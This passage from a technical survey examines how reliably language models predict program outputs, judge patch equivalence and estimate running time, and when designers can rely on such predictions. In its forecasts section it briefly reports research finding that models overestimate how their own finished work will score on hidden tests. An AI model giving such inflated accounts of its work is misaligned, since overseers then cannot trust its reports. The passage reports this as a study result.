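A model can understand a program and still give the wrong output. *CodeReasoner* (2025) examined 50 failures on output prediction, and in 47 of them the model had understood the code but made a mistake in working through its steps. Such failures can have several causes, and each needs a different control.

A model may run out of tokens before it answers, as was also suggested in the Tower of Hanoi dispute. In DexBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 90 empty or incomplete replies to forward questions, and reaching the token limit is one possible reason. To check, researchers can record why each reply ended and rerun the questions with unfinished replies at a higher limit.

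A model can reason correctly about a program and still give the wrong output because of an arithmetic mistake. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) studied the mistakes of four reasoning models on 427 programs and found that calculation errors were the most common. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash calculated 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 instead of 8. The researchers took 439 failures caused by calculation errors, gave the models their reasoning up to the mistake along with the correct value, and had them continue. This reduced the number of wrong answers to 181, a drop of almost 59%. Some of the corrected answers might also have been right on a second attempt without help, so a full control would include a group that simply tried again.

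A model can get an answer wrong because the prompt asks for a form of answer that excludes the right one. Spiess and colleagues tested inputs that make a function stop with an error. The standard CRUXEval prompt asks for a value and doesn't mention errors, and GPT-5.2 named the correct error only 14.8% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction and an example about errors, this rose to 80.6%. Such a prompt should also be tested on ordinary inputs, because mentioning errors may make a model expect them. With a prompt that covered both errors and data types, GPT-5.2's accuracy on ordinary inputs fell from 81.4% to 76.0%, partly because it predicted errors that didn't occur.

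Some mistakes are specific to strings, probably because of how models split them into tokens. In one of Abdollahi and colleagues' examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash traced a program correctly to the string "aaayyyaba" but reported "aaayyyaab". If the model got the answer right when the letters were replaced with numbers in a list, which keeps the computation the same, then the string rather than the program probably caused the mistake.

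Such slips matter to anyone who needs the output, but much less to someone who wants to know whether the model can follow a loop.

### Small differences between high scores

A score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test, even if every answer is easy to interpret. For a model with accuracy *p* on *n* independent questions, the standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. At 94% accuracy on the 800 CRUXEval functions, this is 0.84 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 92.4% to 95.6%.

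The formula is less reliable near 100%, where it's better to count errors. Gemini 3 Pro made seven, which a model with a long-run average of anywhere from about three to 14 could plausibly have made. Claude Opus 4.5, at 98.0%, made about 16, so the nine-question difference is weak evidence that Gemini 3 Pro is better.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question. Suppose one scores 94% and the other 95%, a difference of eight questions. If the higher-scoring model got all the same questions right plus eight more, chance would produce a result this one-sided less than 1% of the time. If instead it got 28 questions right that the other model missed, and missed 20 that the other got right, the difference could easily be luck. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that combining these paired comparisons with averaging over repeated answers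 can detect differences several times smaller. Paired comparisons require each model's answers to every question, which developers often don't publish with their scores.

Related questions make the uncertainty larger. CoRE's 1,978 output questions come from only 60 problems. For a model with 95% accuracy, the margin of error is about one point if all the questions are treated as independent. It would be more than five points if the model got either all or none of the questions about each problem right. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

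A ranking of models that all score between 94% and 99% on CRUXEval may therefore depend on a few dozen questions, some of which may be faulty, memorized or answered differently depending on how the prompt is worded. Harder questions separate models far more clearly, as questions about values inside a loop did in the October 2026 benchmark.

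## Using model predictions when designing algorithms

People who design algorithms with a model's help often act on its predictions before they run anything. They may accept an edit because the model predicts that the output will stay the same, drop an idea because it predicts that the code will be slow, or test only the most promising of a hundred variants. Sometimes they can't run the code because a run would take days or could damage something. Whether a prediction is good enough depends on how often it is wrong and how serious a mistake would be, and both vary widely among these uses.

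### Judging whether a change preserves correctness

A designer who rewrites part of a working algorithm to make it faster needs to know whether the new version gives the same results as the old one. Ugare and Chandra (2026) tested models on a similar problem in *Agentic Code Reasoning*. They gave a model two patches, or sets of changes, for the same bug in a Python project and asked whether the project's tests would have the same results with both. The model could read the whole project but not run it, though it could run small separate scripts to check how Python behaves.

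One pair comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Both patches should return the last two digits of a year:

```python
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]   # patch 1
return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)      # patch 2
```

Patch 1 crashes for the year 476, although both patches seem to return 76. The Django file defines its own `format` function, which expects a date instead of a number. With an ordinary prompt, the model treated `format` as Python's built-in function and answered that the patches were equivalent. Ugare and Chandra then gave it a template that required it to describe each change, trace every test and support each claim with evidence from the code. With the template, the model looked up the definition and answered correctly.

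On 170 difficult pairs, the template raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%, but the model needed 2.8 times as many steps. Judging from the published percentages, it still called 12 of the 70 differing pairs equivalent. These mistakes matter most to a designer because they let a broken change through.

Ugare and Chandra also had the model compare 200 randomly chosen patches, half of them correct, with a known correct solution. It was right 93.0% of the time with the template and 86.0% when given only the problem and the two patches. A simple measure of text similarity was right 73% of the time. In the remaining errors, the model assumed what a function did without tracing it, guessed a library function's behavior from its name, or identified a real difference but dismissed it.

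Models also reject good patches. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a model rejected 219 of 504 patches that had passed the tests for the bug. Some of these rejections were probably right, since a patch can pass a test without fixing the underlying fault. But in five cases the model's reasons mentioned compilation errors, even though the patches had run and passed.

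### Estimating running time

The NAND loop from the worked example goes through its input once, so its running time grows in proportion to the input's length *n*, which is written O(*n*). A simpler program could examine every stretch of the input separately, which takes O(*n*²) time. On 501 copies of 01, the loop makes 1,002 passes, while the simpler program examines 502,503 stretches.

Chambon, Roziere and colleagues (2025), in *BigO(Bench)*, tested whether models can work out from code how a program's time and memory use grow with input size. They labeled each program by running it on larger and larger inputs, measuring both, and finding the type of curve that fit best. People who checked a sample agreed with 84% of the time labels and 82% of the memory labels, so even a perfect model would be marked wrong on some programs.

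The best of 14 models, a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, identified the time complexity correctly 64.2% of the time. Always answering O(*n*) would have scored 39.5%. For memory, the best model scored 47.7%, barely above the 45.4% for always answering O(*n*). On a stricter measure, which requires getting every time complexity of a problem right, further training on 20,000 labeled solutions raised Llama 3.1 70B's score only from 33.8% to 36.5%. Meta's Code World Model did somewhat better on that measure. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

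A newer benchmark, *CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026), tests whether models can work out the complexity of a chain of existing functions, in which each function receives the previous one's result. For example, if one function lists all pairs of *n* items and the next sorts that list, the sort has to handle about *n*² items. The chain then takes O(*n*² log *n*) time, more than either function would take on *n* items. *CodeWalk* also combines problems in bug repair, proofs and program equivalence. Every leading model tested did worse as more problems were combined. In the steepest drop across the four kinds of task, the strongest model fell from 94% on single problems to 35% on groups of three. If its errors had been independent, it would have scored about 83% on those groups.

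A designer can't work out how many seconds a program will take from a correct growth rate alone. In *Counting Without Running*, Bolet, Georgakoudis and colleagues (2025) asked models to count the arithmetic operations on decimal numbers in 577 programs for graphics processors. The newest models, such as GPT-5 mini, classified the workload of every straightforward program correctly. But their counts were often wrong by a factor of ten or more when some of the work wasn't visible in the source code. For instance, a division is a single symbol in the code, but the compiler turns it into a series of operations.

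Predictions of actual running time can be even worse. In *How Long Will My Language Model Run?*, Molakalapalli, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of jobs in which a language model generates text, and asked how long each job would take. Without examples to learn from, the open-weight models Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-OSS-120B underestimated the time by 90% to 99% on average.

If designers can run the program, timing it at two input sizes is a better guide to how its running time grows than a model's prediction. If doubling a large input roughly doubles the time, the growth is probably linear, and if the time goes up fourfold, it is probably quadratic.

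### Choosing which candidates to test

Predictions are most appealing when each test takes a long time. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies candidate programs that train machine-learning models, where a single run can take up to nine hours. The researchers showed a language model two programs for the same task, along with a report on the data, and asked which would perform better.

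DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program in 61.5% of 18,438 pairs and GPT-5.1 in 58.8%, where guessing would give 50%. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the best of five programs 31.1% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Running the programs on data set aside for validation identified the better one in only 72.2% of pairs, because the program that does better on that data doesn't always do better on the final test.

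Such weak predictions can still save time. Zheng and colleagues built an agent that writes ten candidates, uses the model to choose one, and runs only that one. On five scientific tasks, it reached its best result in about a sixth of the time a similar agent without predictions needed. On average, it also outperformed 6% more of the human competitors than the similar agent did. Five tasks are too few to show how far this generalizes, but the saving is plausible, since a prediction takes seconds and a run takes hours.

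Predictions can also help a designer decide which tests to run first. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, 2026) used a model to choose, from the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, 100 that a coding agent seemed likely to fail. The agent failed 53.0% of them, compared with 27.4% of randomly chosen tasks. Using predictions this way is fairly safe because a wrong one only wastes a test. But the results can't show how often the agent fails overall, because the selection favors hard tasks.

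A predictor's accuracy across many different problems can also make it look better than it is. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) examined systems that predict whether a coding agent will fail, and found that they mostly detect hard problems and weak models. They are much worse at detecting whether a particular attempt has gone wrong, which is what a designer comparing a hundred programs for the same problem needs to know.

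### Forecasts that guide an agent

Two recent training methods teach coding agents to forecast results and use those forecasts as they work. *Predict the Product, Not the Observation* (Yu, December 2026) introduced PreVision because an agent sees the same confirmation after an edit whether or not the edit fixed the bug. During training, PreVision adds verified forecasts to the agent's reasoning at important decisions. These forecasts cover whether the code will pass the official tests and how the finished program will behave.

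PreVision raised the agent's success rate by 10.4 percentage points on a set of tasks called SWE-MM, and by 7.7 points on a second set that combines SWE-rebench V2 and ScaleSWE, compared with training the agent without forecasts.

*ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to predict the result of each action and state whether it trusted the prediction. After the action ran, the training rewarded or penalized the agent for its prediction. If *q* is the accuracy the researchers want from trusted predictions, the penalty for a wrong one is *q*/(1 − *q*) times the reward for a right one. With *q* at 80%, the penalty is four times the reward, so trusting predictions earns a positive reward on average only if more than 80% of them are right.

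With this training, Qwen3-32B solved 57.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 6.2 points more than with matched training that left out the forecasts. Its forecast accuracy rose from 44% to 69%.

These gains contrast with Meta's experiment on small models, where training on execution traces improved output prediction but not software repair. One likely reason is that PreVision and ANTE have the agent make predictions during the task and act on them. ANTE's training also gives feedback on individual steps, so some of its gain may come from that feedback rather than from the predictions. Neither method replaces running the code, which the agents can still do.

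Without such training, agents seem to make poor use of forecasts. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), agents could call a simulator to see what an action would do. Some used it less than 1% of the time, agents misused about 15% of its predictions, and performance sometimes fell by up to 5%. Models are also too optimistic about their own work. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), each model read the record of its finished engineering task and predicted how the work would score on hidden tests. Every model overestimated its score on average, by amounts ranging from 13 points (Beam 1.0) to 40 points (Gemini 4 Argon).

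### A prediction as a filter

Suppose a designer has 100 candidate changes to an algorithm, of which 5 are improvements. A model predicts which ones will help. Its sensitivity, the share of real improvements that it flags, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of the other candidates that it rejects, is also 90%. On average, the results look like this:

| | Flagged | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
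| Improvements | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Other candidates | 9.5 | 85.5 | 95 |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

If a designer accepted all 14 flagged candidates without testing them, only 4.5 of them, or about 32%, would be real improvements, even though the model classifies 90% of the candidates correctly. Real predictors may do worse. On their difficult pairs, Ugare and Chandra's model correctly classified 93.0% of the equivalent patches and 82.9% of the different ones. At those rates, if 5 of 100 changes were good, only about 22% of the changes it flagged would be good.

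The filter is much more useful if the designer then runs the flagged candidates. Let a run cost *R* and a prediction cost *P*. Testing everything costs 100*R* and finds 5 improvements, or 20*R* for each. With the filter, the cost is 100*P* + 14*R* for an average of 4.5 improvements. The filter is cheaper per improvement if

(100*P* + 14*R*) / 4.5 < 20*R*,

which means that a prediction must cost less than 76% of a run.

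If each run takes nine hours and each prediction takes one minute, the filter reduces the total from 900 hours to about 128. If each run takes one second, testing everything takes less than two minutes, while the predictions alone take 100 minutes. Many algorithm tests are similarly short. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) also found that working through a task by reasoning is far less efficient than running a program that does it.

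The filter discards one in ten improvements on average, which hardly matters if new candidates are easy to produce. When predictions take almost no compute, the compute for 100 runs is enough to screen about 714 candidates and run those that pass. This would yield about 32 improvements, compared with 5 from running 100 candidates without the filter.

The loss matters much more when only one candidate would be a breakthrough, because the filter then has a 10% chance of discarding it. The risk may be higher if that candidate is unusual, since sensitivity for unusual ideas can be much lower than the 90% average. A model that predicts a program will behave like the familiar algorithm it resembles could reject the program despite a change that makes it better. Designers can estimate this loss by also running a random sample of the rejected candidates.

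### Systems that run every candidate

The best-known systems for discovering algorithms with language models don't filter by predicted output. They run what the model writes. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, combined a language model that proposes programs with an evaluator that runs and scores them. Its successor AlphaEvolve (2025) uses the same basic loop on larger pieces of code. In simplified form, it looks like this:

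```python
pool = [(start, run_and_score(start))]
while budget_left():
    parent = pick_good_program(pool)    # favors high scores
    child = ask_model_to_edit(parent)   # the model proposes a change
    score = run_and_score(child)        # the computer runs the result
    if score is not None:               # None: a crash or a wrong result
        pool.append((child, score))
        pool = keep_best(pool)
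```

The user supplies a description of the problem, a first program and usually the evaluator. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve compiles, scores and ranks each new program and returns only the best correct ones to the pool. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the model introducing variation and the evaluator measuring fitness.

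This loop can work even if the model is wrong about the output of every program it writes, as long as some of the programs are improvements and the evaluator scores them higher. The search drops programs that score poorly and keeps good ones, even if the model proposed them for the wrong reason. A model that understands programs better may need fewer attempts, so its ability to predict affects how fast the search goes but not whether a result is valid.

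Later systems make the method more widely available. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites several, including OpenEvolve and EvoX. Another system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Under equal conditions, it also did better than OpenEvolve and another open system, ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine problems.

The evaluator has to measure the right thing, which can be difficult. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions.

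Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, released in June 2026 and developed with the evaluation group METR, gives an idea of what agents can do when they can observe outputs. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, but it can run the original from the command line to see what it prints for a given input, rather than having to predict it. The agent's version must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on hidden tests.

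Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Claude Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, but every model failed on the most complex programs. Models may have seen the original source code in training, and Epoch AI can't rule out that this helped, but they also rebuilt several programs for which its checks found no sign of memorization.

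### Code that is costly or unsafe to run

Some code can delete files, spend money or open a security hole, so it makes sense to read it before running it. Part of this review doesn't need a prediction, because some assumptions can be checked directly. *StateMirror* (2026) identifies the assumptions behind a coding agent's next command, such as that a file or module exists, and checks them with commands that change nothing. These checks can't show everything the command will do.

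For security patches, *PATCHEVAL* (2025) recommends running the original attack against the patched program, then ordinary tests to see whether the patch broke anything else. A model that only reads the patch usually misses errors that appear when the program runs. Even dangerous code can often run safely on an isolated machine with copied data.

If a full run is impractical, running the program on a smaller input may still reveal a mistake. If neither run is possible, Ugare and Chandra's template is probably the best-supported option. However, their results came from ordinary repairs to well-known Python projects, so a reviewer shouldn't expect 93% accuracy on a program that controls machinery.

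### Practical rules

It is best to run the code whenever practical and compare the results with something more reliable than the model's own tests. *FeatureArc* (2026) divides programming work into stages with hidden tests. When an agent's own tests passed at the end of a stage, the code passed the hidden tests only 52.7% of the time, only slightly above the 50.4% average for all stages. Vechev (2026) found in *TestSuiteBench* that test suites written by leading agents caught fewer than 60% of planted faults.

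Algorithm designers often have a better check than a model's prediction, because a slow, simple program can give them the right answers. For the NAND problem, a program that examines every stretch separately could check the fast loop on all 2,046 strings of one to ten characters almost instantly.

A designer who can run only part of a program can ask the model for intermediate values as well as the output, then check the values that the partial run produces. For example, they might ask for the variables after the first ten passes of a loop, then run just those passes. A wrong value is a good reason to reject the whole prediction. Correct early values are weaker evidence that the output is right, because errors become more likely as a run continues.

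Many new algorithms are altered versions of famous ones, and model predictions about these deserve particular caution. Older models often predicted the original's output instead, even for short programs. If a model predicts the same output for both versions, it is safer to run both before relying on the prediction.

Finally, it helps to test the model on your own programs by having it predict the results of past changes, with the known results hidden and the same prompt you plan to use later. The test should include several candidates for the same problem, so that the model can't score well just by recognizing which problems are hard. It also needs enough real improvements to estimate the model's sensitivity well. If the model flags 45 out of 50 improvements, its sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%.
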